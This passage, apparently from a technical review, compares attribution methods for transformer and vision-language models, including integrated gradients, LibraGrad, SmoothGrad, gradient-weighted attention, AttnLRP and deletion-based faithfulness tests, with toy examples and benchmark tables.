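| Input times gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
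| Integrated gradients from (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

Another option is to score pairs of features as well as single ones. Integrated Hessians, the method of *Explaining Explanations* (2020), applies integrated gradients a second time, to each feature's own score. For $uv$, a formula in *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) gives 0.25 to each input alone and 0.5 to the pair. Calculating the scores for $\min(1, u+v)$ in the same way gives about 0.67 to each input alone and −0.35 to the pair, so the sign of the pair's score distinguishes the two models. But the method still gives the image alone 0.25 for $uv$, where the image alone has no effect. *Distributing Synergy Functions* criticizes this and proposes assigning single and pairwise effects directly.

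CLIP's similarity score resembles $uv$, because it multiplies an image vector by a text vector. A user can apply integrated gradients to such models by holding the caption fixed and computing scores for the patches, so *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) overstates the problem when it calls the method inapplicable. However, those scores do not link patches to particular words. The study uses integrated Jacobians, a generalisation that scores every pair of a patch and a text token.

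### Saturation

The zeros for $\min(1, u+v)$ are a case of saturation, in which the score no longer responds to a feature that helped to raise it. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a one-feature network, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1-x)$. The score rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero. Integrated gradients attributes the full score of 1 to $x$, because the path from 0 to 2 includes the interval where the score rose.

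The choice of target score can add to the problem. With two possible answers, the probability $p$ of "yes" changes at a rate of $p(1-p)$ as the margin $\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$ changes. This rate is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$, so a confident answer produces gradients about 25 times smaller than an undecided one. The attributions of all tokens shrink by the same factor, which preserves the ranking within a map but makes maps for different questions hard to compare. Explaining the margin instead of the probability avoids this effect, but it doesn't remove saturation inside the network, which can affect some tokens and not others.

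*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) measured how redundancy distorts gradients in transformers, though for internal components rather than inputs. The correlation between the size of a component's gradient and its causal importance was 0.72 for reversing a sequence and 0.27 for sorting one, and it fell as low as −0.18 in single training runs. Removing the components whose gradients overstated their importance all at once did 14 times as much damage as predicted from removing them one at a time, so they had been compensating for each other. These redundant components had large gradients, whereas the redundant inputs in the toy model have none, so redundancy can evidently increase or decrease gradients.

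### Noise in deep networks

Gradient maps of deep networks often look speckled, with very different scores for neighbouring patches. A common explanation is gradient shattering. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) describes this as a loss of similarity between the gradients at nearby inputs. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues built networks that take one number as input and output another, with 200 units in each layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. The gradient changed gradually from one input to the next in a network with one hidden layer, but looked like random noise in one with 24. According to their theory, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is $1/2^L$ for $L$ layers, or about one in 17 million for 24 layers.

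Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, blames shattering for speckled maps and describes gradient methods as especially fragmented in multimodal transformers. The evidence for that link is weak. The steep decline in correlation applies to networks without skip connections, but transformers have skip connections, which add each layer's output to the token's existing vector. Balduzzi and colleagues derived a much slower decline, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, for networks with skip connections, normalisation and rescaling. At 100 layers, the predicted correlation was 0.7 or 0.1, depending on the rescaling. Their analysis also concerns untrained networks, and they expected training to reduce the effect.

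*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) offers an explanation specific to transformers, which often multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. Input times gradient counts such a product twice, as it does for $uv$. Division causes the opposite error. Layer normalisation divides a vector by its own spread, so doubling the vector leaves the output unchanged, and the input-times-gradient scores of its entries sum to almost zero. In a network with many such steps, some routes from input to output get too much credit and others too little.

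LibraGrad corrects the backward pass without changing the model's output. It treats attention weights and normalisation denominators as constants, and it halves the gradient through certain products. Mehri and colleagues tested the correction on ViT-B, an image classifier, with 1,000 images from each of four datasets. They deleted patches in order from highest score to lowest and measured how quickly the predictions deteriorated, where a higher number means a better attribution map.

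| Order of deletion | Standard gradients | Corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.9 | |
| Integrated gradients | 36.6 | |
| Input times gradient | 37.0 | 38.1 |
| Raw attention | 43.1 | |
| Grad-CAM variant | 44.5 | 56.8 |
| FullGrad+ | 48.1 | 62.8 |

FullGrad+ adds up input times gradient over all layers and includes the network's constant terms. Input times gradient computed only at the input gained little from the correction, which suggests that the correction helps most when an explainer also uses deeper layers. Integrated gradients did no better than input times gradient, so saturation was probably not the main weakness here. Raw attention beat both overall because of its results on ImageNet and a set of pet photographs. Input times gradient did slightly better than raw attention on medical X-rays and a collection of difficult ImageNet images.

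If the correction halves the gradient, it turns (1, 1) for $uv$ into (0.5, 0.5), but it leaves (0, 0) for $\min(1, u+v)$ because the cap makes both gradients zero. Treating attention weights as constants could also cause larger errors in a vision-language model than in an image classifier. Suppose the question matters because it directs the answer token's attention to a particular patch. The corrected gradient credits the patch but doesn't credit the question for directing attention there.

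SmoothGrad is an older reply to noisy gradients. It adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the input $n$ times and averages the gradients:

$$\mathrm{SmoothGrad}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \epsilon_j)}{\partial x_i}$$

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of a model's score over noisy copies of the input, so the result depends less on irregularities at a single point. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues) compared SmoothGrad with ten other explainers on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten medical datasets. With 25 noisy copies per image, SmoothGrad ranked last overall on the transformer ViT-Base, but first for images of the eye on ResNet-50, an older convolutional network.

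Smoothing worked better when combined with integrated gradients. On ImageNet with ViT-Base, the combination tied with Grad-CAM on average rank, and its maps were more stable under small changes to the image, with a sensitivity of 0.15 compared with 0.40 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM ranked first overall on ViT-Base and second on CLIP's image encoder, behind occlusion. Kowsar and colleagues discarded CLIP's text encoder, so their results do not cover explanations that depend on a caption.

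SmoothGrad does not fix saturation. The benchmark used noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. In $\min(1, u+v)$, noise of that size almost never takes $u+v$ from 2 to below 1, so the average gradient stays practically zero. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer language and vision-language models, found integrated gradients more reliable than plain gradients or SmoothGrad in both kinds of model. The ViT-B result shows that this advantage does not hold for every model and test.

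Studies that directly measure gradient maps in vision-language models are still small. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) examined 20 images in which an object conflicts with the model's learned knowledge. It compared gradients with the attention of 20 heads that help the model rely on the image. The comparison measured each map's intensity on the object relative to the background. Gradients scored 1.74 in Gemma 3 and 1.88 in LLaVA-NeXT, and the selected heads scored significantly higher in both. Maps score higher when they highlight the object, so the measure assesses plausibility more than faithfulness. The heads also had an advantage over ordinary attention maps because the researchers had already identified them as relevant to the conflict.

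### The choice of reference input

Integrated gradients depends on both the input and a reference input. Each score contains the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so if the reference image is black, every black pixel in the photograph scores exactly zero. A black racket would be missing from a pixel-level map even if the model had relied on it.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference input whose target score is close to zero, such as a black image for object recognition. Users can then read the attributions as shares of the target score. This advice is hard to follow for "no" answers in VQA, because a model given a black image and the question "Is there a tennis racket?" will probably answer "no". Suppose the probability of "no" is 0.95 for the black image and 0.97 for a photograph of an empty street. The attributions then add up to 0.02, the difference between the two, and the map shows what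 distinguishes the street from a black image rather than why the model answered "no".

*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) argues that no reference image is neutral for every purpose, and that black, white, blurred and random references often give inconsistent maps. Expected gradients, an earlier method, averages over several references, which reduces the influence of any one arbitrary image. The weighted version first rates each reference by the model's behaviour and gives the better ones more influence. The paper reports more accurate attributions on standard vision benchmarks. The user still has to choose the references, and the scores are harder to interpret because they explain the difference from an average of many images.

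For text, the usual baselines are a vector of zeros, a mask token and a padding token. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes all three and warns that attributions are reliable only if the baseline is suitable. It also discusses a variant that replaces the straight line from baseline to input with a path better suited to words, but this brought no consistent improvement on the language model RoBERTa.

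*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains that text is particularly difficult for models that generate one token after another because they never learn to treat zeros or padding as missing information. The paper's own model learns by filling in masked tokens, so its mask vector does represent "no information at this position". Integrated gradients can start from that vector, but the points along the path are still blends of a mask and a word, which the model does not normally receive. LLaVA-style models have no equivalent vector.

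### Lost signs

Many gradient maps discard the sign of the attribution scores. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. *Generalizing from SIMPLE to HARD Visual Reasoning* (2025) multiplies pixel values by gradients in a vision-language model, treats pixels with positive scores as important, and displays the top 1%. Other maps show absolute values.

Clipping negative attributions to zero hides evidence against an answer, while taking absolute values makes that evidence look like support. For the question "Is the street empty?", a clipped map for "yes" omits a pedestrian who counts against that answer, and a map of absolute values shows the pedestrian as brightly as if the patch supported "yes".

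However, a negative score is not always evidence against the answer. According to Mehri and colleagues, standard gradients assign misleading negative contributions to the denominators in layer normalisation. Clipping may therefore remove some errors along with real counter-evidence. To check whether a negative score is real counter-evidence, a researcher can grey out the patch and see whether the probability of "yes" rises.

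### Patches and words on one scale

*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) builds a reference input for a vision-language model by replacing the image with black and the user's text with padding tokens, while keeping the prompt's template and special tokens. The black image is still a real picture, which the model can describe as black, whereas the model has probably never been given a row of padding tokens as a question.

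Integrated gradients then moves image and text along the path at the same pace, but their evidence may not emerge at the same pace. The features of a dim photograph may be recognisable early on, while a vector halfway between padding and "racket" may mean nothing. In the toy models, suppose that the image evidence is complete halfway along the path, so $u = \min(1, 2\alpha)$, while $v = \alpha$. For $uv$ the image gets

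$$\int_0^{0.5} \alpha \cdot 2\, d\alpha = 0.25$$

and the text gets 0.75. For $\min(1, u+v)$ the total reaches the cap at $\alpha = 1/3$, so the image gets 2/3 and the text 1/3. Both models still have $u = v = 1$ for the real input, and neither has any preference for one modality. A claim that an answer depended 75% on the text can therefore be a product of the reference input.

Gradient methods also need a way to turn vectors into token scores. Summing signed integrated gradients over a token's embedding dimensions gives each token a share of the same change in the model's output, so patches and words at least have a common unit. Plain gradients lack a common unit because they measure change per unit of vector length, and image and word vectors can differ greatly in length.

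*Real Images, Worse Judgments* calculates each modality's share from the absolute scores of its tokens, which removes the scores' common unit. Suppose that 576 patches each have a random error of +0.01 or −0.01, and that ten words each contribute 0.1. With signs, the errors mostly cancel, and their sum is typically within about 0.24 of zero, while the text sums to 1. Without signs, the patches add up to 5.76 and appear to account for 85% of the total. The study also approximated the integral with only eight steps, which may have left larger errors than the usual 20 or more.

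Measurements with other explainers suggest a bias against the image. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked image and text tokens together in current vision-language models, mainly Qwen3-VL-8B. In one example the model correctly counted two dogs, but two existing explainers ranked no image patch among their top ten tokens. Option letters, punctuation and words from the question took up much of the ranking. The seven explainers compared did not include plain gradients or integrated gradients, so the size of the bias for ordinary gradients remains unknown. The closest method tested was AttnLRP, which sends relevance backwards through the network under modified rules.

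Yuan and colleagues correct the scale by masking. They record the fall in the response's log-probability after masking all image tokens ($D_I$), all text tokens ($D_T$) and both ($D_{IT}$). The image's contribution is then

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T\right)$$

with the same formula for the text after swapping the two. They rescale the image scores until the totals for image and text match these contributions, which leaves the order of the patches among themselves unchanged.

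To test the rescaling, they restored or deleted tokens in order of their scores and recorded the likelihood of the original response. Without rescaling, the joint ranking's score fell from 0.610 to 0.602 for restoring tokens, where higher is better, and rose from 0.187 to 0.200 for deleting them, where lower is better. Removing the part of their method that traces evidence through the model's written reasoning worsened the scores far more, to 0.470 and 0.273. The mismatch in scale was therefore a minor problem on this test. The masking also relies on the padding vector, so the correction is subject to the same uncertainty about what counts as an empty input.

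The correction does not distinguish the two toy models either. The three drops in score are 0, 0 and 1 for $\min(1, u+v)$ and 1, 1 and 1 for $uv$, but the formula gives each modality 0.5 in both models.

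## Methods that combine attention with gradients

Attention weights show where information could flow but not whether it mattered to a particular answer. Input gradients are specific to an answer but often noisy. Gradient-weighted attention is meant to address both weaknesses by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the target score with respect to that weight.

The gradient supplies much of what a bare weight leaves out. In one head, the output for token $i$ is a weighted sum of value vectors, $O_i = \sum_j A_{ij} V_j$. The gradient of the target score $y$ for a single weight is therefore a dot product:

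$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}} = V_j \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial O_i}$$

The gradient of the score with respect to token $j$'s attention weight is large and positive if the token's value vector is long and points in a direction that raises the score through the later layers. It is negative if that direction lowers the score. A sink token with a large attention weight but a very short value vector will therefore usually have a small product of weight and gradient.

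Like input times gradient, the product of attention weight and gradient assumes that the output changes at a constant rate, in this case as the weight drops to zero. In the saturated toy model $\min(1, u+v)$, the gradient is zero, so every such product is zero too.

### The 2021 method step by step

Chefer and colleagues turned gradient-weighted attention into a map for models with several kinds of attention. Their explainer needs one forward pass and one backward pass. In each layer it multiplies every head's attention matrix by its gradient, entry by entry, sets negative products to zero, and averages over the $H$ heads:

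$$\bar A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\left(0,\ \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{(h)}} \odot A^{(h)}\right)$$

It also keeps a relevance matrix for each pair of modalities. $R^{tt}$ contains the relevance of text tokens to each other, $R^{ii}$ does the same for image tokens, and $R^{ti}$ and $R^{it}$ link the two modalities. Each row of $R^{ti}$ gives the relevance of the image tokens to one text token. Before the first layer, each token contains only its own content, so $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$ start as identity matrices and the other two start at zero.

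The explainer then goes through the layers from input to output. Let $s$ be the modality whose tokens a layer updates and $q$ the other modality. For self-attention the rules are

$$R^{ss} \leftarrow R^{ss} + \bar A\,R^{ss}, \qquad R^{sq} \leftarrow R^{sq} + \bar A\,R^{sq}$$

The rule for $R^{sq}$ accounts for the image information a word receives when it attends to another word whose representation already contains some.

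Suppose a model processes two image patches, A and B, and an answer token, T, in one sequence. A took in some of B's content in an earlier layer, which left an entry of 0.4 in A's row. The next and last layer has two heads. Only T's row matters in this layer, because the model reads its answer from T and the gradients in the other rows are zero.

| T's row | A | B | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1: weight × gradient | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10 | 0.3 × 0 = 0 |
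| Head 2: weight × gradient | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.7 × (−0.8) = −0.56 | 0.1 × 0 = 0 |
| Average after removing negatives | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |

The update is then

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.4&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0.20&0.05&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0.4&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.4&0\\0&1&0\\0.20&0.13&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In T's row, A now scores 0.20 and B scores 0.13. B gets 0.05 directly and 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.08 through A. Raw attention averaged over the two heads would have given each patch 0.4.

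Cross-attention has its own rules. When the tokens of $s$ attend to the tokens of $q$, the updates are

$$R^{sq} \leftarrow R^{sq} + (\bar R^{ss})^{\top}\bar A\,\bar R^{qq}, \qquad R^{ss} \leftarrow R^{ss} + \bar A\,R^{qs}$$

The factor $\bar R^{qq}$ accounts for earlier mixing within $q$. By the time a word attends to an image region, that region may already contain content from other regions. The rule for $R^{ss}$ covers content that passes from the words into the image tokens and back.

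The bars on $\bar R^{ss}$ and $\bar R^{qq}$ indicate normalisation. Each matrix starts as the identity, and gradients tend to make the part accumulated afterwards small by comparison. Chefer and colleagues rescale each row of the accumulated part to sum to one, then add the identity back. This gives equal weight to a token's own content and the content it took from others, the same fixed split that rollout assumes.

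The final map comes from the row of the classification token. In LXMERT this token belongs to the text, so the word scores come from its row in $R^{tt}$ and the image scores from its row in $R^{ti}$. VisualBERT needs only one matrix and the first self-attention rule. Yuan and colleagues describe GLIMPSE as extending gradient-weighted attention to generated text by adding up relevance over the generated tokens.

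### Experiments on question answering and detection

Chefer and colleagues tested the maps on 10,000 random questions from the validation set of the VQA dataset. They removed the tokens of one modality step by step, left the other modality intact, and computed the area under the accuracy curve. If a map is good, accuracy stays high when its lowest-ranked tokens go first and drops quickly when its highest-ranked tokens go first. The results for LXMERT were:

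| Explainer | Image, lowest first (higher is better) | Image, highest first (lower is better) | Text, lowest first (higher is better) | Text, highest first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method | 63.24 | 51.10 | 48.70 | 21.61 |
| Transformer attribution | 61.46 | 52.75 | 48.24 | 21.68 |
| Partial LRP | 60.90 | 52.82 | 45.15 | 24.22 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 61.34 | 54.17 | 38.32 | 32.56 |
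| Grad-CAM on attention | 60.08 | 59.21 | 37.99 | 34.14 |
| Rollout | 58.64 | 57.23 | 32.05 | 39.29 |

Transformer attribution is an earlier explanation method by the same three researchers. It weights attention heads with gradients and with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network. Partial LRP uses LRP only to weight the heads of the last layer.

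The 2021 method came first in all four columns, but its lead over raw attention was much larger for words than for image regions. Grad-CAM's ranking of the regions was almost useless, since removing the highest-ranked regions first had nearly the same effect as removing the lowest-ranked first. Rollout's ranking of the words was even worse, since removing the lowest-ranked words first reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-ranked first.

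The comparison on image regions somewhat favours the 2021 method, because none of the older explainers had a rule for cross-attention and Chefer and colleagues adapted them by using only the last cross-attention map. On VisualBERT, which has no cross-attention, the 2021 method and Transformer attribution performed about equally well except in a test on words, where the 2021 method was clearly better.

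Rollout failed on LXMERT's words but did far better in ViT-Base, an image-only model, so the failure does not extend to every transformer. On ImageNet photographs, rollout scored 53.10 with the lowest-ranked patches removed first and 20.05 with the highest-ranked removed first. The 2021 method scored 54.61 and 17.32, and Transformer attribution scored 54.16 and 17.03.

In another experiment, Chefer and colleagues used DETR, an object detector whose decoder has a separate token for each object it might find. DETR learned to draw boxes around objects, not to outline them. For each confident detection, the researchers used an automatic threshold to split the relevance row into object and background, then compared the resulting mask with human outlines in 5,000 photographs from the COCO dataset. They measured average precision, which rises with the share of masks that overlap well enough with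 a human outline.

The 2021 method reached an average precision of 13.1, compared with 7.2 for Transformer attribution, 5.6 for raw attention, 4.7 for partial LRP, 2.3 for Grad-CAM and 0.1 for rollout. DETR's own boxes scored 51.8 on the detection task. The 2021 method's lead came mostly from large objects, where it scored 24.6 and raw attention scored 6.9. For medium objects, its average recall was 23.9, compared with 21.8 for raw attention.

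These numbers come from a lenient version of COCO's evaluation, which normally counts a mask only if its overlap with the human outline (the area they share divided by the area they cover together) is at least 0.5. Chefer and colleagues lowered this threshold to 0.2 and left out small objects. They explained that explainers are not designed to produce solid masks, that thresholding can leave holes in the masks, and that a mask can be no better than the bounding box it is based on. They added in a footnote that under a stricter threshold the older explainers scored only slightly above chance, while their own method scored two to three times chance.

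The lower threshold is defensible for ranking explainers, because a test that nearly all of them fail cannot distinguish between them. But the test measures plausibility, not faithfulness. For example, a detector might use only the front and rear edges of a bus to place its box. A faithful map would then cover only those edges and lose points.

In ablation tests on COCO, average precision fell from 13.1 to 11.7 without the normalisation, and to 0.1 when each layer's matrix replaced the accumulated one instead of being added to it. The normalisation made little difference on LXMERT's image regions, where the score for removing the highest-ranked regions first was slightly better without it, at 50.60. Chefer and colleagues point out that LXMERT receives only 36 detected regions and that the top-ranked one is usually the same with or without normalisation.

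Adding LRP back into the 2021 method lowered LXMERT's image score from 63.24 to 62.41 when the lowest-ranked regions were removed first, and changed the other three scores by less than half a point each. The paper recommended leaving LRP out because it needs custom code for every kind of layer, whereas the 2021 method needs only the attention matrices and their gradients.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

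LRP divides the output score among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share again, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. Unlike a gradient, LRP is meant to measure how much an input contributed to the actual output (Šula, 2026, *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*).

The principle behind LRP is conservation: the relevance scores in every layer should add up to the output score. For a linear layer with inputs $x_i$ and weights $W_{ij}$, the basic rule gives each input a share in proportion to what it contributed:

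$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k W_{kj} + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron whose value and relevance are both 2, they receive relevance scores of 3 and −1. LRP can therefore show evidence against an answer, which the 2021 method discards.

LRP began as a way to explain image classifiers. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers to find out which heads mattered, but did not trace relevance back to the input. Doing so is harder because attention contains operations that LRP's linear rule does not fit.

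Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for these operations. When attention multiplies a weight by a value vector, the linear rule would count the product twice, as input times gradient does. AttnLRP gives each factor half:

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\,R(O_{jp})$$

The value vectors receive the other half of the relevance by the same formula, summed over $j$ instead of $p$. The same rule applies to the product of queries and keys, so relevance can also reach the words that directed attention to a patch.

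The softmax, which turns the comparison scores $x_i$ into attention weights $s_i$, is more awkward. It produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output does not come from the input at all. AttnLRP approximates the softmax by a linear function with a constant term and lets that term absorb some of the relevance:

$$R(x_i) = x_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i\sum_j R(s_j)\Big)$$

For example, comparison scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If a total relevance of 1 is assigned entirely to the larger weight, its comparison score receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24, and the constant term absorbs the other 0.76. Achtibat and colleagues count this 0.76 as conserved, but no patch or word receives it, so the scores in the final map may not add up to the target score.

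Earlier researchers had tried to pass on all the relevance at the softmax. When Achtibat and colleagues did this for a question about a Wikipedia article on Mount Everest, the scores reached about $\pm 10^{15}$ and the map looked like noise. AttnLRP's scores for the same question stayed between −4 and 4.

AttnLRP treats the denominator in layer normalisation as a constant, as LibraGrad does, because a linear approximation at the actual input would leave almost all the relevance in the constant term. Vision transformers also need the γ-rule, which reduces noise by giving more weight to contributions that have the same sign as the neuron's output. The user has to tune γ to the model and the dataset.

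AttnLRP takes little compute to run. With a common memory-saving technique, it needs two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas explainers that remove tokens one at a time need a forward pass for each token. Most of the effort is in the programming, because each kind of operation needs its own backward rule. Software has made this easier since 2021. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) formulates attention-aware LRP as input times gradient with small changes to the backward pass. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers* (LXT), the AttnLRP library, offers a quick version for common models and a mathematically explicit version, labelled "slow" in its documentation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes applying the rules to the graph of operations that the software already records for backpropagation, which would avoid separate code for each model.

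### How AttnLRP performed

Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens with a baseline value, once in order from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves. A larger area indicates a better ranking, and random rankings scored about zero. They tested an image classifier, ViT-B-16, and a language model, LLaMA 2-7B, which classified film reviews and predicted the next word of Wikipedia articles.

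| Explainer | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7B, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Grad-CAM on attention | 0.27 | −0.82 | 2.01 |
| Rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| 2021 method | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 | | |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

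CP-LRP is an older variant that treats attention weights as constants and sends relevance only through the value vectors. With the γ-rule added, it nearly matched AttnLRP on the image classifier. So most of AttnLRP's advantage there came from the γ-rule's noise reduction in ordinary layers, and its new rules for attention added only 0.13. In the language model, which did not use the γ-rule, the new rules made a substantial difference.

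The 2021 method came second on Wikipedia, ahead of CP-LRP. It also did well at finding the answer to a question in a passage of text. With the language model Flan-T5-XL, its top-ranked token lay in the marked answer 94% of the time, the same rate as AttnLRP. But its positive scores overlapped less with the whole answer than AttnLRP's did (0.53 compared with 0.84), which Achtibat and colleagues attribute to background noise. None of these models takes both an image and a text, so the results provide little evidence about how relevance divides between the two.

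*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) finds that the scores from AttnLRP's rule for products depend on how the multiplication is grouped in the code. For example, $x_1x_2x_3$ is 24 when the inputs are 2, 3 and 4. The rule splits relevance in half at each multiplication, so the inputs score 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$. Both groupings compute the same function, and setting any one input to zero makes the output zero. Integrated gradients from zero would give each input 8 under either grouping.

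You and colleagues confirmed the effect in a small network whose attention had no softmax, so they could regroup the products. Standard attention has a softmax between its two products, which prevents this regrouping. The example proves that the rule is partly arbitrary, but not that this arbitrariness distorts maps of real models much.

Their experiment with BERT, a language model, is more relevant to practice. On two sets of reviews, they compared relevance scores with the change in output when they left out one token at a time. CP-LRP agreed better with these changes than AttnLRP, although AttnLRP does better when tests remove many tokens in order. Treating attention weights as constants helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rules could do better in the early ones. You et al. suspect that the linear approximation of the softmax fails where attention is spread evenly.

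Leaving out one token at a time is a biased test of explanations, though. When $u = v = 1$, leaving out either input doesn't change $\min(1, u+v)$, so an explainer that credits both would count as wrong. Like LibraGrad, CP-LRP also cannot credit a question for directing attention to the right patch, because it gives no relevance to queries and keys.

### What the hybrids leave out

Achtibat and colleagues object that the 2021 method can produce only positive attributions. In the worked example, patch B raised the score by 0.10 in one head and lowered it by 0.56 in the other. The method gives B a final score of 0.13, whereas keeping the signs in that layer would give −0.15. B therefore appears to support the answer, although on balance it counted against it. Mapping the competing answer as well can recover some of the lost evidence, because a patch that lowers the score for "yes" often raises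 the score for "no".

AttnLRP keeps negative scores, but the γ-rule weakens them. As γ grows, contributions that oppose a neuron's sign shrink toward zero. The version of AttnLRP that did best on images uses this rule, so it understates some of the counter-evidence.

The scores of the 2021 method have no fixed unit either. The gradient of an early attention weight already includes the effects of later layers, and the update then multiplies it by the later layers' gradients again. Doubling the scale of the target score doubles every gradient in the example. Patch A's score doubles to 0.40. Patch B's direct share doubles to 0.10, but its share through A quadruples to 0.32, so B now scores 0.42 and overtakes A, even though the model and its answer are unchanged. Switching from the margin between "yes" and "no" to the probability of "yes" also rescales every gradient, so this choice of target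 score can reorder the patches, which it does not do with ordinary gradients.

The relevance matrices omit feed-forward layers, which affect the map indirectly because the gradients pass through them. But these layers can amplify or erase part of the information in a token. If a word token contains information from two patches and a feed-forward layer erases one patch's share, the matrices still assign relevance to both patches. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of LRP for transformers also skipped these layers.

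Šula's results suggest that the tokens' content holds useful information that gradient-weighted attention misses. His explainer breaks each patch's vector into features with a separately trained network, multiplies each feature by its gradient, and uses the result to adjust the attention matrices of the 2021 method. On chest X-rays, endoscopy images and photographs, three faithfulness measures improved by 1.8% to 43%, and none got worse. These are relative gains from Šula's own tests, all on image classification. *FocusViT* also builds on gradient-weighted attention, but weights heads and combines layers differently.

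AttnLRP assigns relevance to individual neurons inside feed-forward layers. Given the words "Ice bears live in the", the language model Phi-1.5 predicted "Arctic", and AttnLRP identified a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. Achtibat and colleagues switched that neuron off and strongly amplified another linked to sweets, and the model then wrote that the bears live in a candy store. The demonstration is weaker than it looks, because amplifying a neuron enough may change the output even if the neuron contributed nothing to it before.

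### Which methods count as attention-based

Researchers disagree on how to classify hybrid methods. In their survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation*, Karim and Wildes (2023) place the 2021 method under attention interpretability, separately from gradient-based methods. Achtibat and colleagues also classify it as attention-based, but they classify Grad-CAM on attention maps as backpropagation-based, although both methods multiply attention weights by gradients.

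| Explainer | Uses attention weights | Needs a backward pass | Depends on the answer | Can show negative evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, rollout | Yes | No | No | No |
| Grad-CAM on attention | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| 2021 method | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| CP-LRP | As constants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AttnLRP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

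Whether a combined method is labelled attention-based or gradient-based can determine which family appears to perform better. On LXMERT, the 2021 method beat both raw attention and Grad-CAM, so the result supports whichever family the method is assigned to. The label also hides practical requirements. Surveys put both rollout and the 2021 method under attention, but someone who can read a model's attention weights and cannot run a backward pass can use only rollout.

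## Testing an explanation by removing parts of the input

Most comparisons between explainers, including the LXMERT results that favoured gradient-weighted attention, rely on removal tests. These tests require only an order in which to remove patches or words and a way to read the model's output, so nobody has to judge where the evidence lies. But the tester has to replace each removed patch with something, and the choice of replacement can determine which explainer scores best.

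### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (2018) introduced the two most common versions of this test. In deletion, a researcher removes patches from the highest score to the lowest and plots the probability of the model's answer against the share of the image removed. In insertion, the researcher starts from an empty image and restores the patches in the same order. The result is the area under the curve. A smaller area is better for deletion and a larger one for insertion (*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, 2020).

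Suppose an image has four equal patches, and an attribution map ranks them A, B, C, D. The model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 on the intact image. As the patches disappear in that order, the probability falls to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the area is

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{0.9+0.4}{2} + \frac{0.4+0.2}{2} + \frac{0.2+0.1}{2} + \frac{0.1+0.1}{2}\right) = 0.30$$

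A poor map ranks the same patches D, C, B, A. Removing D leaves the probability unchanged, and then removing C, B and A lowers it to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. The area under this curve is 0.70.

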